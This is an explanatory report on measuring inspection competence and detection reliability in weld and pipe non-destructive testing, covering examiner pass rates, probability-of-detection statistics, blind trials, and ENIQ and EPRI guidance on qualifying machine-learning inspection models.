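The best evidence on this comes from medicine. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) reports a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, run by Andrew Bean, who also led the benchmark review, and colleagues. The study used descriptions of ten medical situations. Participants were asked what condition might be responsible and what the person should do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had one of three chatbots to help them, while a control group could use any source they liked.

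When given the cases directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, on average. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure. Some participants left out details that the model needed. In other conversations, the model mentioned the right condition but the participant left it out of the final answer. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor trials in which another language model played the patient predicted these failures.

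The models were GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, all from 2024 and since overtaken by newer chatbots, which may ask better questions when a description is incomplete. The participants were also laypeople, whereas an inspector knows which details matter in a weld. The gap in inspection could therefore be much smaller, but an exam score doesn't measure it. For example, a Level II inspector might ask a chatbot about an echo from the root of a weld and forget to mention that the welder left a steel backing strip in place, which can produce a harmless echo. The chatbot might give a good answer about root cracks, and the inspector might then order a repair on a sound weld.

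### Certified examiners and the 47% pass rate

For human examiners, an inspection company's own Level I, II or III qualification does not guarantee proficiency, according to Franklin, Siefert and Downs (2026) in *NDE Examiner Proficiency Challenges with Inservice Volumetric Exams*. They report a 47% pass rate in EPRI's laboratory assessments of examiners on girth welds, which join lengths of steam pipe end to end in gas and coal power stations. A typical gas-fired plant with two gas turbines has more than 200 of these welds, in pipes that carry steam at over 1,000°F (about 540°C).

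The 47% is hard to interpret without knowing how many examiners took the assessment or what certificates they had. With 30 examiners, chance alone could easily put the figure anywhere from about 30% to 65%, and with 300 the range would be roughly 41% to 53%. EPRI Journal's *Taking Ultrasonic Inspection to the Next Level in Australia* (2021) reports more than 470 proficiency assessments since 2012, but not how many involved girth welds. Franklin and colleagues say the EPRI programme and others like it have reached only a small fraction of practitioners, who may not be typical. EPRI also offers training and assessment courses, and the presentation argues that rules should make enhanced training and proficiency mandatory.

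The nuclear industry's figures are similar and better documented. Cumblidge and D'Agostino analysed results from 2011 to 2014 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Calculating Inspector Probability of Detection Using Performance Demonstration Program Pass Rates*. In manual tests on ferritic steel welds, 62 of 125 inspectors passed at the first attempt. Inspectors may try three times in a year, and 101 of the 125 eventually passed.

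Inspectors can find well over half the flaws and still have a pass rate of about 50%. Cumblidge and D'Agostino consider a test that requires an inspector to find at least eight of ten flaws. An inspector who finds 74% of flaws on average will pass about half the time. A group of such inspectors would therefore have a 50% pass rate, but so would a group in which half the inspectors find every flaw and the other half find none. Retests help distinguish the two groups, because after three attempts 87.5% of the first group would have passed, compared with 50% of the second. The real results fell in between. From the pass rates, Cumblidge and D'Agostino conservatively estimate that inspectors detect 75% to 85% of flaws in laboratory conditions. EPRI's 47% could likewise come from a group of mostly decent examiners taking a strict test, or from a group that includes many who should not be inspecting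 steam pipes.

Even a pass in a practical test is an imprecise measure of one person's skill. Inspectors who look for stress corrosion cracks in reactor pipes have to requalify every three years, and only 63 of 110 (57%) passed the manual test at the first attempt. According to EPRI's *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2007), the regulator had worried for years that examiners were losing their skill between tests. Cumblidge and D'Agostino offer a less alarming explanation. In one of their simulations, about 66% of a group of fairly similar inspectors who had just passed the test passed again when retested immediately. With only 110 people, chance could produce the actual result of 57%, so most of the failures may be due to the short test rather than fading skill.

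Laboratory tests also make everyone look more capable than they are in the field. Cumblidge and D'Agostino say detection cannot be measured directly in the field, because nobody knows the true state of the welds in a working plant and few of them contain flaws. Occasionally a missed crack turns up later. Franklin and colleagues describe an inspection of main steam pipes with six-inch-thick walls, at an 895-megawatt coal unit, that reported no indications. Two years later, another inspection found numerous cracks, including some more than three inches long in the middle of the wall, and the repairs took weeks. They find it implausible that the damage developed in two years. An investigation concluded that the technique and equipment used in the first inspection could not have detected it.

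A more careful inspector with the same equipment and technique would still have missed the cracks. Choosing a technique that works is a Level III's responsibility, and the written Level III exam is supposed to cover it.

Their other case is an end cap on a boiler that makes steam from a gas turbine's exhaust. The plant inspected components of this design in spring 2025, had doubts about the technique, and inspected again a year later. It found a ten-inch crack that was within a few thousandths of an inch of leaking. The ten extra days of shutdown cost around $7.5 million, at about $750,000 a day in lost power.

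In EPRI's records of about 350 tee fittings, where one pipe branches off another, 40% had discrepant readings. Inspectors had often made the mundane mistake of mislabelling the direction of flow or confusing north with south. An inspector can find a crack and size it correctly but still send the repair crew to the wrong side of the pipe. A multiple-choice question to catch this would be difficult to write, because telling north from south is easy in an exam room.

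The National Board (2026), which publishes an American inspection code for boilers and pressure vessels, is considering a proposal for proficiency rules. The proposal says that examiners miss flaws as often as they report false ones, and that the code does not define a proficient examiner. Sean Franklin submitted it, so it isn't independent support for the EPRI presentation, and the agenda entry includes no data. The committee responded by setting up a task group.

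### Exams that candidates can take with a chatbot

Chatbots that can pass an exam also make a pass weaker evidence of a person's competence. A candidate who sits the exam at home can photograph each question with a second phone and get an answer in seconds. The score then measures the chatbot's answers, and the candidate may lack the years of practice that normally come with a pass. A webcam helps, but it doesn't show the whole room.

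The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants introduced remote exams during the pandemic, but announced in December 2025 that it would allow them only in exceptional circumstances from March 2026. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that cheating methods were advancing faster than the association could improve its safeguards. In the United States, the council of engineering licensing boards, NCEES, already held its national licensing exams at supervised test centres.

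In inspection, the risk that a candidate uses a chatbot to pass depends on the certification scheme. A British Level 2 candidate has to find flaws in a specimen with a probe while an examiner watches, and a chatbot is not much use for that. It could more obviously help a British Level 3 candidate draft a procedure. Under SNT-TC-1A, one company may supervise its written exam closely while another lets trainees take it at their desks, and a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell how the exam was supervised.

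Letting candidates use a chatbot would make the exam more like the job if inspectors will have one at work, and engineers have long taken some exams with reference books open. The medical study is a good reason not to rely on such an exam alone, because the participants had a knowledgeable assistant and still couldn't get the right answer out of it. Lesthaeghe's dispersion curves are another, because ChatGPT got them right only with expert coaching. Examiners could set one supervised paper without any help, to test what the candidate knows, and another with a chatbot whose answers include some deliberate mistakes, to see how many the candidate catches.

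## Measuring detection and false calls in blind trials

Examiners can test a candidate by planting known mistakes and counting how many the candidate catches. Engineers test inspection systems the same way, using cracks instead of mistakes. In a blind trial, the inspector never sees the key showing where the cracks are. If software reads the data, its developer must not see the key either.

The main measure is probability of detection (POD), the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. According to Bertenshaw's *Report from the Aerospace Workshop on Technique Validation and Standards*, Ward Rummel developed the idea in the US aerospace industry in 1972, when cracks of only about 6 mm could be critical in an airframe. Aviation's usual guide to POD trials is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), better known as MIL-HDBK-1823A.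 Its stated aim is to determine the largest crack a system can miss rather than the smallest it can find. An airline gains little from knowing that an inspector once found a 0.5 mm crack if the same inspector sometimes misses 5 mm ones.

### From hits and misses to a curve

The simplest score is the number of cracks found divided by the number present, but it depends on which cracks the organisers chose. A trial full of large cracks makes any system look good. Analysts can group the cracks by size, but then each group is small. Meyer and Holmes (2022), in *Guidance for Performing Probability of Detection Analysis for Nuclear Power Component Inspections*, give results from an international trial in which several teams used ultrasound on welds between different metals in reactor piping. These are the figures for cracks running around the smaller pipes:

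| Crack depth, as a share of wall thickness | Found | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crack (false calls) | 21 of 844 | 2.5% | 1.5% to 3.8% |
| Up to 10% | 16 of 36 | 44% | 28% to 62% |
| 10% to 20% | 15 of 24 | 63% | 41% to 81% |
| 20% to 30% | 31 of 34 | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| 30% to 40% | 14 of 16 | 88% | 62% to 98% |
| 40% to 50% | 14 of 16 | 88% | 62% to 98% |
| 50% to 60% | 7 of 8 | 88% | 47% to 100% |
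| 60% to 70% | 22 of 25 | 88% | 69% to 97% |
| 70% to 80% | 8 of 8 | 100% | 69% to 100% |

The teams found all the deepest cracks, but eight hits out of eight would not be surprising even if the true rate were 75%.

Analysts get more out of the same data by assuming that detection rises smoothly with size. A common choice is the logistic curve:

POD(*a*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b*₀ + *b*₁ ln *a*)))

Here *a* is the flaw size, ln is the natural logarithm, and *b*₀ and *b*₁ are estimated from the trial. A larger *b*₁ makes the curve steeper, and for a given *b*₁, *b*₀ sets the curve's position along the size axis. If *a*₅₀ is the size that inspectors find half the time, the odds of finding a flaw of size *a* are (*a*/*a*₅₀) raised to the power *b*₁. With *a*₅₀ = 2 mm and *b*₁ = 4, the odds for a 4 mm crack are 2⁴, or 16 to 1, which is a POD of 94%. For a 1 mm crack, the odds are 1 to 16, a POD of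 6%. The curve reaches 90% at about 3.5 mm.

To fit the curve, analysts look for the values of *b*₀ and *b*₁ that would have made the actual results most likely. Suppose an inspector missed a 1 mm crack and found cracks of 2 mm and 4 mm. Under the curve above, the chance of those three results is 0.94 × 0.50 × 0.94, or about 44%. If *a*₅₀ were 3 mm instead, the chance would be about 12%, so the first curve fits better. Three cracks are far too few, however. Also, because both cracks found are larger than the one missed, a steeper curve can always fit better, and the calculation never reaches final values for *b*₀ and *b*₁. A useful trial needs some sizes at which inspectors find some cracks and miss others.

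The analyst then works out which other curves the data can't rule out, and the edges of that family form the confidence bounds. Aerospace buyers usually ask for a90/95, the crack size at which the lower 95% bound reaches a POD of 90%. It is larger than a90, the size at which the best-fitting curve reaches 90%, and the gap shrinks as the trial grows. The 95% describes the reliability of the estimate, not the share of inspectors who find 90% of cracks. If engineers repeated the whole trial many times with fresh specimens, about 95% of their a90/95 values should be at least as large as the true a90.

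The Department of Defense recommends at least 60 flaws for a hit/miss trial, preferably 120, and at least three times as many sound sites as flawed ones. It also warns about the choice of formula, which can change the result. In one of its worked examples, a90/95 is 0.197 inches (5.0 mm) if the formula uses flaw size itself and 0.211 inches (5.3 mm) if it uses the logarithm of flaw size. The first formula fits that data set better. An analyst who tried several formulas and reported the smallest a90/95 would make the inspection look better than it is.

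Meyer and Holmes call a90/95 arbitrary and say nuclear studies have given it little weight. In some of those studies, the lower confidence bound on detection probability never reached 90% at any crack depth tested. Plant operators may also care more about how detection varies with crack depth than about a90/95, because that variation determines how likely a crack is to go undetected through several inspections.

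### Using the strength of the signal

A hit/miss record does not distinguish an echo that barely passes the reporting threshold from one that fills the screen. If the equipment also records the strength of each signal, analysts can use it, and the Department of Defense then accepts a minimum of 40 flaws instead of 60. Analysts plot signal strength, written *â*, against flaw size, fit a line, measure the scatter around it, and calculate how often the signal from a flaw of each size would exceed the threshold.

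Suppose the average signal is 20 units per millimetre of crack, with a standard deviation of 10 units, and inspectors report anything above 50. They catch half of 2.5 mm cracks, which average exactly 50, and 90% of cracks of about 3.1 mm. If sound metal gives signals averaging 20 units with the same scatter, about 0.13% of sound locations produce a false call. Lowering the threshold to 40 reduces the crack size they catch 90% of the time to about 2.6 mm but raises the false-call rate to about 2.3%, roughly 17 times as high. A hit/miss trial at one threshold would not reveal that trade-off.

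The method works only if the line is straight, the scatter is about the same at every size and follows a bell curve, and the errors are unrelated to one another. Many machine-learning models give each region a score between 0 and 1 that resembles a signal strength. These scores often bunch at the two ends, and when they do, a straight line with even scatter would fit them poorly and a hit/miss trial would be safer.

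### Twenty-nine hits out of 29

Some buyers only want to know whether a system finds at least 90% of one kind of flaw, such as root cracks 5 mm deep, so they don't need a curve. If the true rate were 90%, the chance of 29 hits in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, and a lower true rate would make it smaller. Since that is under 5%, engineers treat 29 out of 29 as showing at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. Twenty-eight out of 28 isn't enough, because the chance of that is 5.2%.

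The number of consecutive hits needed to support a claimed rate *p* is the first whole number above ln 0.05 / ln *p*. A claim of 95% needs 59 hits, 99% needs 299, and 99.9% needs 2,995. Each extra nine requires about ten times as many specimens, which soon becomes unaffordable when each specimen is a welded pipe with a manufactured crack.

A good system can also fail this test. One that finds 98% of flaws has only a 56% chance of finding all 29. A test that allows one miss needs 46 flaws to hold a 90% system's chance of passing to about 4.8%. The 98% system would pass this longer test about 77% of the time. In its guidance on testing radiation detectors, NIST, the American measurement institute, treats this as a trade-off between the buyer's risk of accepting a bad system and the maker's risk of having a good one rejected. The organisers must fix the number of flaws in advance, because a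 developer who could ask for 17 more after missing one in 29 would have a higher chance of passing by luck.

The calculation depends on three assumptions. The flaws must be independent, so that finding one does not make finding the next more likely. The specimens must represent the parts and flaws that inspectors will meet, because detecting 29 smooth machined notches proves little about detecting branching corrosion cracks. The system must also stay the same. The Department of Defense expects another demonstration if anyone changes the process settings afterwards, and wants the trial to use the software planned for production. For a machine-learning system, that means freezing the model and fixing its threshold.

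European nuclear operators rely on technical justification partly because blind trials need so many flaws. ENIQ gives the example of 59 flaws to show 95% detection, and a plant would have to repeat the trial for each type of defect. Gandossi and Simola (2007), in *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology*, propose counting the written justification as a number of imaginary trials. They start by treating every detection rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This has the same effect as one extra hit, so their version of the rule needs 28 hits instead of 29. In one example, a system finds ten flaws out of ten, which alone supports 90% confidence that it detects at least about 81% of flaws. Experts then judge the justification to be worth 20 more trials, with 19.5 successes, and the figure rises to just over 90%.

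Most of the evidence in that example is the experts' opinion of a document. Gandossi and Simola acknowledge this, and a stated number is at least easier to challenge than a vague expression of high confidence. Their method can also count against a system. If the justification suggests that some defects could escape detection, the experts add imaginary misses, and the plant may need more real specimens than it would have without the document.

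### Many pictures of one crack

A scanner can record hundreds of images of the same crack, and software can make thousands more by shifting or rescaling them. A developer might then report 990 hits out of 1,000 images from a trial that contains only five cracks.

The Department of Defense uses a barrel of red and green apples to explain the problem. Somebody draws one apple, and five inspectors in turn agree that it is red. Their agreement is evidence that they are consistent, but the last four looks give no more information about the proportion of red apples in the barrel.

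Using repeated images of the same crack greatly weakens the 29-hit rule. A model might always find nine cracks out of ten and always miss the tenth, perhaps because that crack's faces are pressed tightly together. It would have a 4.7% chance of a perfect score on 29 separate cracks, but a 90% chance on 29 images of one randomly chosen crack.

Nuclear trials have a milder version of this problem. Meyer and Holmes explain that when ten teams each examine the same ten flaws, analysts record 100 observations. The repeats are useful for comparing teams, and the trial in the table above needed them because its specimens held only about 20 different cracks of that kind. The confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow to show how the teams would do on new cracks. In a later exercise, researchers digitally altered signals from a few real cracks to make 66 "virtual" flaws, more than the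 recommended 60. Whether these count as separate flaws depends on how much the alterations changed what makes a crack hard to find.

Pooling unlike parts can also produce false precision. In a Department of Defense example using real inspection results from four engine disks, treating the disks as alike gave an a90/95 of 0.132 inches (3.4 mm). Allowing for the differences between disks raised it to 0.788 inches (20 mm), although the average curve stayed the same. The smaller figure reflects only the uncertainty about the average of those four disks, not how badly the inspection might do on a fifth. An AI developer makes the same mistake by pooling scans from four plants and quoting one narrow interval to a buyer who runs a fifth.

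### When nearly everything is sound

Real components contain far fewer flaws than test specimens do. Suppose a model divides the scans from a plant into 10,000 regions, of which ten contain flaws. It detects 95% of flaws and makes false calls on 3% of sound regions. On average, the results would be:

| | Flawed regions | Sound regions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 299.7 | 309.2 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,690.3 | 9,690.8 |
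| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

An inspector who reviews the flags will find about one real flaw for every 32 false flags. The model's accuracy, the share of all regions it classified correctly, is 97%. A program that never flags anything would score 99.9%, because it would misclassify only the ten flawed regions. Accuracy is therefore close to useless for comparing systems when flaws are rare.

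Two other measures separate the model from the useless program. Recall, another name for the detection rate, is the share of flaws that the model flags, 95% here. Precision is the share of flags that are real flaws, about 3%. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false-call rate from 3% to just under 0.1%.

Precision depends on how common flaws are, so a figure from a blind trial will not hold in a plant. If a trial has three sound regions for every flawed one, the minimum ratio the American handbook recommends, the same model would have a precision of about 91%. A developer could honestly quote that figure, and an inspector at the plant would still find that 97 out of 100 flags were false. The buyer should ask for the detection and false-call rates and recalculate precision using a realistic flaw rate.

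A model with low precision can still be useful. Before the scan, one region in 1,000 was flawed, but among the regions the model left unflagged, only about one in 19,000 is. Whether that reduction justifies using the model depends on how long each flag takes to check and what happens if a missed flaw stays in service. A second method that responds to different features of the metal might clear up the false flags, but running the same model again would not, because it would probably make the same mistakes.

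The false-call rate also depends on the size of a region. The trial with 21 false calls in 844 counted each 25 mm of sound weld as one opportunity. An earlier trial used a different length, so Meyer and Holmes recalculated the newer results with 100 mm sections to compare the two. If false calls were independent, 2.5% per 25 mm would become nearly 10% per 100 mm, with no change in the inspection. A vendor could therefore make a false-call rate look better by dividing the scan into smaller regions. The rate per weld or per component is harder to manipulate and better reflects the practical effect of false calls. At 3% per region, a weld with 100 regions would almost always have at least one false call.

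Measuring false-call rates also takes large samples. The Department of Defense asks for at least 100 opportunities to support a false-call rate below 1%, which seems lenient. With no false calls in 100 sound regions, the true rate could still be almost 3% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 sound regions with no false calls, by the same calculation as the 29-hit rule.

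AI developers often report a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-call rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen flawed region higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect model gives 100%. The curve is useful for choosing a threshold, and for comparing two models on the same data without fixing a threshold first.

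The Department of Defense advises against ROC curves for inspection because they don't account for how rare flaws are or how large they are. Rarity mattered less when radar operators used the curves in the Second World War, because a formation of bombers approaching the English coast was probably hostile. A model could also have an excellent curve because its test set was full of 15 mm cracks, and still be poor at detecting 3 mm cracks. Separate ROC curves for each size band would partly address the size problem. A precision–recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes, accounts for rarity, but only if the test data contain flaws at about the rate found in service.

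### What an Appendix VIII pass can exclude

Appendix VIII, the American nuclear code's rules for performance demonstration, turns all this into a pass or a fail. It judges missed flaws, false calls and sizing errors separately, so a candidate can't make up for poor detection with accurate sizing. In the example that Cumblidge and D'Agostino used to interpret pass rates, the candidate must find at least eight of ten flaws. The binomial formula gives the chance of meeting that requirement:

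| Share of flaws the candidate finds in the long run | Chance of finding at least 8 of 10 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 95% | 99% |

The test is good at stopping candidates who find half the flaws or fewer, but poor at separating a candidate who finds 80% from one who finds 90%, even though the first misses twice as many. At the 95% confidence level used in the 29-hit rule, finding eight of ten flaws supports a claim of only about 49% detection, and finding all ten supports about 74%.

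A limit on false calls is meant to stop candidates from passing by guessing, since one who reported a crack in every section would find all ten. Suppose the specimens also include 20 sound sections and the candidate may make no more than three false calls. A candidate with a 5% false-call rate would meet that limit 98% of the time, and one with a 20% rate would meet it 41% of the time. A candidate who tossed a coin for every section would meet both the detection requirement and the false-call limit about once in 14,000 attempts.

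Sizing needs its own score because a plant uses the measured depth to decide whether a pipe can stay in service. Kurtz, Heasler and Anderson design separate tests of detection and sizing for the same reason in *Performance Demonstration Requirements for Eddy Current Steam Generator Tube Inspection*. A common measure of sizing error is the root-mean-square error. If an inspector measures cracks of 5, 8 and 12 mm as 6, 6 and 13 mm, the errors are +1, −2 and +1 mm. These average to zero, even though every measurement was wrong. Squaring the errors, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives 1.4 mm. The root-mean-square error still treats underestimates and overestimates alike, though underestimating a crack is usually more dangerous.

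EPRI has used the large body of accumulated qualification results to estimate POD curves. For one group of reactor pipe welds it had 1,675 observations of cracks running around the pipe, compared with 183 in the international trial. But Meyer and Holmes point out that the programme exists to qualify people and procedures, and was not designed to measure performance fully. Its data contain many more detections than misses, and the curves they compare come from passed examinations only. Using only passes overstates detection, because candidates who find 74% of flaws in the long run will have found about 85% in the eight-of-ten tests they pass.

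Repeated attempts weaken a short test further, and a developer can adjust a model and resubmit it in days. If five versions each found 60% of flaws and were each tested on new specimens, the chance that at least one would pass is about 60%. Reusing the same specimens is worse, since the developer can tune the model to them. The Department of Defense described this as a common practice in 2009 and said it should stop. It recommends that a third party keep the results, and that organisers split large specimen sets, disclose one part and keep the rest for later trials.

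A small trial cannot rule out rare failures on large flaws. The logistic curve makes this easy to overlook, because it climbs towards 100% as cracks get bigger, whatever the data. That is reasonable for an ultrasonic echo, which usually grows with the crack, but less safe for a machine-learning model, which might miss a large crack because nothing like it was in the training data. In experiments on synthetic data, a neural network trained on small datasets occasionally made errors far from its average, even when the signal was free of noise. Lindgren, in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, compares such an outlier to missing a large flaw. A model that missed one large crack in every 100 would still have a 75% chance of finding all 29 large cracks in a trial. Analysts can fit a curve that levels off below 100%, but they would need hundreds of large cracks to tell whether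 it levels off at 99%.

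## Qualifying an inspection system that contains machine learning

No plant is likely to pay for hundreds of specimens with large cracks to test one piece of software, so whoever approves the software needs other evidence too. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (June 2021), known as Recommended Practice 13, advises European nuclear operators on what to ask for. It is also meant for inspection companies and qualification bodies, the independent panels that judge inspection systems.

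ENIQ treats a system with a machine-learning model much like any other. The inspection company still writes a technical justification, and the system still goes through practical trials. The differences arise because training sets the model's criteria for calling an echo a crack, and these are spread over so many fitted numbers that nobody can defend them one at a time. Engineers who write a conventional procedure can defend each criterion, usually with physics.

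The detailed advice covers only supervised learning, in which the developer trains the model on recordings from specimens with known flaws, each labelled with its position, type and orientation. ENIQ compares this to inspectors practising on open specimens.

### Four uses of a model

ENIQ distinguishes four uses of machine learning by how much of the inspector's work the model does. Characterisation here means deciding what kind of flaw caused an indication, such as a flat crack or a round pore.

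| Use | What the inspector reviews | What needs qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Second check | All the data, independently of the model | Arguably nothing, but the model may influence the inspector |
| Support | All the data, with alerts from the model | The model, because its alerts influence the inspector |
| Partial substitute | Only the regions the model flags | Detection and positioning, plus characterisation and sizing if the model does them |
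| Full autonomy | Nothing | Detection, positioning, characterisation and sizing |

ENIQ concludes that the model needs qualification in all four cases. The argument is weakest when the model serves as a second check. The inspector analyses all the data anyway, and ENIQ grants that one could conclude no qualification is necessary. But it objects that the inspector may see the model's results and change the report to match. A company could prevent that by locking the inspector's report before anyone runs the model, though an inspector who knows that software will check the same weld later might still look a little less carefully.

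An EPRI technical brief from October 2022 sets a different boundary for qualification and lists four uses that do not need it. A utility could use the model to oversee its inspection contractor, to estimate how many analysts it will need at the next outage (the planned shutdown when a reactor is inspected), or to decide which components to inspect first. Examiners could also use it to review the previous outage's data shortly before they start. This last use is hard to reconcile with ENIQ's reasoning, because an examiner who has just seen where the model flagged the previous data has a good idea of where it would flag the new data.

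Using the model as a partial substitute, where an inspector reviews only the areas it flags, saves the most work of any use that keeps an inspector involved. But if the model misses a crack, nobody looks at that part of the weld, whereas an inspector who reviewed everything might still find it. ENIQ therefore describes the model as taking over responsibility for the areas without flags.

### What the written case has to explain

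In a conventional technical justification, a validated model of the sound beam can extend a trial result from cracks at 10 degrees to cracks at 15 degrees. Physics can still predict the echo from a crack at 15 degrees, but no comparable theory predicts whether a neural network will recognise it, so the developer has to run the network on such echoes and report the results. ENIQ therefore expects the case for a machine learning model to rely more on experiments than on physical reasoning. Physical reasoning has the narrower role of showing that any simulated or altered signals in the training data resemble real ones.

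The inspection company must describe the algorithm well enough for the qualification body to work out how it could fail, but it doesn't have to justify every parameter. A decision tree, for example, sorts signals through a series of simple questions. Its reasoning is easy to follow, but a small change in the training data can produce a completely different tree. Many older methods flatten a scan into one long list of numbers, which loses track of which echoes were next to each other. A convolutional network slides small filters across the scan, so it can recognise a pattern wherever it appears. This helps it find cracks, which could be anywhere in a weld, but its reasoning is much harder to follow than a decision tree's.

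The company must also describe the training data. The qualification body needs to judge whether the data cover the flaws the inspection is meant to find, include enough sound material, and are free of any bias that could distort the results. Developers normally keep three sets of data. They fit the model to the training set and use a test set to monitor progress. Because they choose between versions by their test scores, the chosen version's score is partly luck. The third set, for qualification, gives a fair score only if the developers haven't used it during development.

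A model overfits when it does well on the data its developers used but badly on new flaws. ENIQ wants evidence that this hasn't happened, normally from unseen data, and an estimate of how much the results depend on the particular training examples. Cross-validation is one way to get that estimate. A developer with 100 flaws might divide them into five groups of 20, train five models on 80 flaws each, and test each model on the 20 left out of its training. If the models find 19, 20, 19, 20 and 19 flaws, the choice of examples hardly matters. If one finds only 12, its test group probably contains a kind of flaw missing from the other four groups, and the finished model may do just as badly on other kinds that none of the 100 examples cover.

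For the main performance figures, ENIQ accepts POD curves, ROC curves or another measure that the company can defend. The US Department of Defense is less permissive and advises against ROC curves for inspection.

ENIQ also recommends watching false calls closely, as an early warning. A model's performance should get worse when the incoming data differ from its training data, and since nearly all of a plant's material is sound, the decline should show up first as extra false calls. In the earlier example of a plant with 10,000 regions and ten flaws, any inspector would notice the about 300 extra false calls if the false-call rate doubled from 3% to 6%, but not the one extra missed flaw if detection fell from 95% to 85%.

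EPRI's results fit this. Its model flagged 5% or less of the material in two studies of real plant data, but 13% in data from an American plant recorded with an inspection set-up that was rare in the training data. It still flagged every flawed region in that plant's data. But a deteriorating model won't always flag more. A worn probe or a thick coating could weaken every echo, and the model might then flag fewer regions and miss more cracks. An unusually low number of flags should therefore also prompt a check.

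### Why the model has to stop learning

A trial's results apply only to the software version tested, so ENIQ requires companies to freeze the software before qualification. The qualification body can then treat it like any other program with a version number.

ENIQ describes one way to keep training a model without changing the tool in use. The frozen model does the inspections while a copy learns from the new data. Inspectors are not allowed to use the copy's results, but the company can submit the improved copy for qualification as the next version. ENIQ's detailed advice does not cover continuous learning.

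Freezing a model can prevent useful corrections, as EPRI's own field trial illustrates. The team first ran its model on data from the plant's previous outage, and the model flagged about 5% of the material. Many of the flags came from a harmless condition at the ends of the tubes. The team retrained the model on site with three of the plant's files, checked it against benchmark data to make sure detection hadn't suffered, and cut the flags to 2%. They did this after the outage had begun but before the inspection started. This was possible because their analysis ran alongside the official inspection and didn't count towards it. EPRI's proposal for qualified use would rule out such a repair, since any change to the model would invalidate its qualification.

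ENIQ expects a frozen model to be more consistent than people, whose performance varies even when they are highly experienced. The model will always produce the same flags from the same data. This consistency is less useful when the model misses a crack, because it will miss that crack at every outage until the crack or the data change. If an inspector had an independent 80% chance of finding a crack each time, the inspector would miss it three times in a row less than 1% of the time. But the results of real inspections aren't that independent. At the American plant with the unusual set-up, examiners missed or misjudged cracks in several successive inspections, while EPRI's model flagged the flawed regions every time.

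### One blind trial, with different hard cases

A conventional qualification often has an open trial, to test whether the procedure works, and a blind trial, to test whether the inspector can carry it out. ENIQ recommends merging them for a system that uses machine learning, because the inspector has less to do and the distinction between procedure and inspector matters less. The merged trial should be blind, and the model's developers should not know anything about its data beforehand.

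The merged trial still has to test the procedure's limits, as an open trial would. ENIQ suggests including flaws smaller than the inspection is required to find. The model can miss these and still pass, but the results help the qualification body judge the model's margin. If the requirement is to find every crack at least 5 mm deep, a model that also finds most 3 mm cracks has more margin than one that starts missing cracks at 4.9 mm. For flaws of the required size and above, the pass criterion may be 100% detection, with separate limits on errors in measured size and position.

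Trials normally include some worst-case flaws, chosen because they are physically hard to detect. A crack at a bad angle, for example, may reflect most of the sound away from the probe. Such flaws are hard for a model to detect too, but a model can also miss an indication that any inspector would consider relevant if its training data contained too few similar examples. ENIQ therefore suggests treating flaw types that were rare in the training data as worst cases.

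To follow this advice, the qualification body has to know what was in the training data, because flaws that are hard for one model may be easy for another. For example, the real flaws available to train EPRI's model for reactor vessel heads all ran along the tubes, so the developers altered recorded signals to create virtual cracks running around the tubes. A real crack running around a tube would therefore be an obvious worst case for this model, even if its echo was strong. EPRI reports that the model flagged cracks of this type in later tests.

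ENIQ thinks a single blind trial may reduce the number of mock-ups a plant needs, although machine learning models may need extra flaws. ENIQ would also allow some systems to skip practical trials, for instance if the model has already worked in similar settings and the company can show that the incoming data haven't changed.

In April 2026, ENIQ issued a new edition of its overall methodology. The only listed change that concerns machine learning is the addition of Recommended Practice 13 to a table of recommended practices in an appendix. The methodology isn't a code or standard, and the parties involved decide whether to qualify an inspection. ENIQ's conclusion that every model needs qualification is therefore advice, unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding. The new edition recognises three kinds of qualification body: an independent organisation, an independent and long-standing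 part of the utility, or a panel set up for one job. All three kinds may now have to judge training data as well as ultrasound.

### EPRI's two-stage test

ENIQ's flow chart puts the qualification of the procedure and software before a blind test for the human analysts. EPRI's 2022 brief turns a similar sequence into a practical exam for the American system. It starts from an existing rule that a procedure must detect 100% of the flaws in its qualification test. If inspectors will look only at what the model flags, the model must flag every flaw in that test.

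The inspection company first writes the model into its procedure and hands the frozen version to the qualification body. The test then has two stages:

1. The model processes recorded data from the specimens, and the qualification body checks its flags against the key. If it has missed even one flawed region within the procedure's scope, the exam is over and the system has failed.
2. If the model has flagged them all, a human candidate reviews only the flagged regions and decides which contain flaws. The qualification body marks those decisions under the usual limits for detection and false calls.

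A procedure could also require the candidate to review a set distance on either side of each flag, which would help if the model tends to mark only the edge of a crack.

The test shows whether the model or the inspector missed a flaw. But in service their errors combine. If the model flags 95% of flaws and the inspector recognises 90% of those, together they find 85.5%. The first stage is also less demanding when it contains fewer flaws. A model that flags 95% of flaws in the long run would flag all ten in a ten-flaw test about 60% of the time.

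The first stage doesn't limit the number of flags, so a program that flagged everything would pass. The candidate would then take the ordinary exam with all the data. Such a program would be useless but not especially dangerous, so it makes sense for EPRI to put the strict limit on misses.

EPRI tried out the first stage on its vessel-head model, using more than five times the data that a normal procedure qualification requires. It reports these results along with those from three other studies:

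| Data | Share flagged | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Past inspections at a US plant where examiners had missed or misjudged flaws | 13% | Flagged every flawed region |
| A new vessel head with 65 penetrations | Under 1% of the unflawed data | Not tested |
| Field trial with 78 penetrations | 5% at first, 2% after retraining | Same results as the inspection company's full review |
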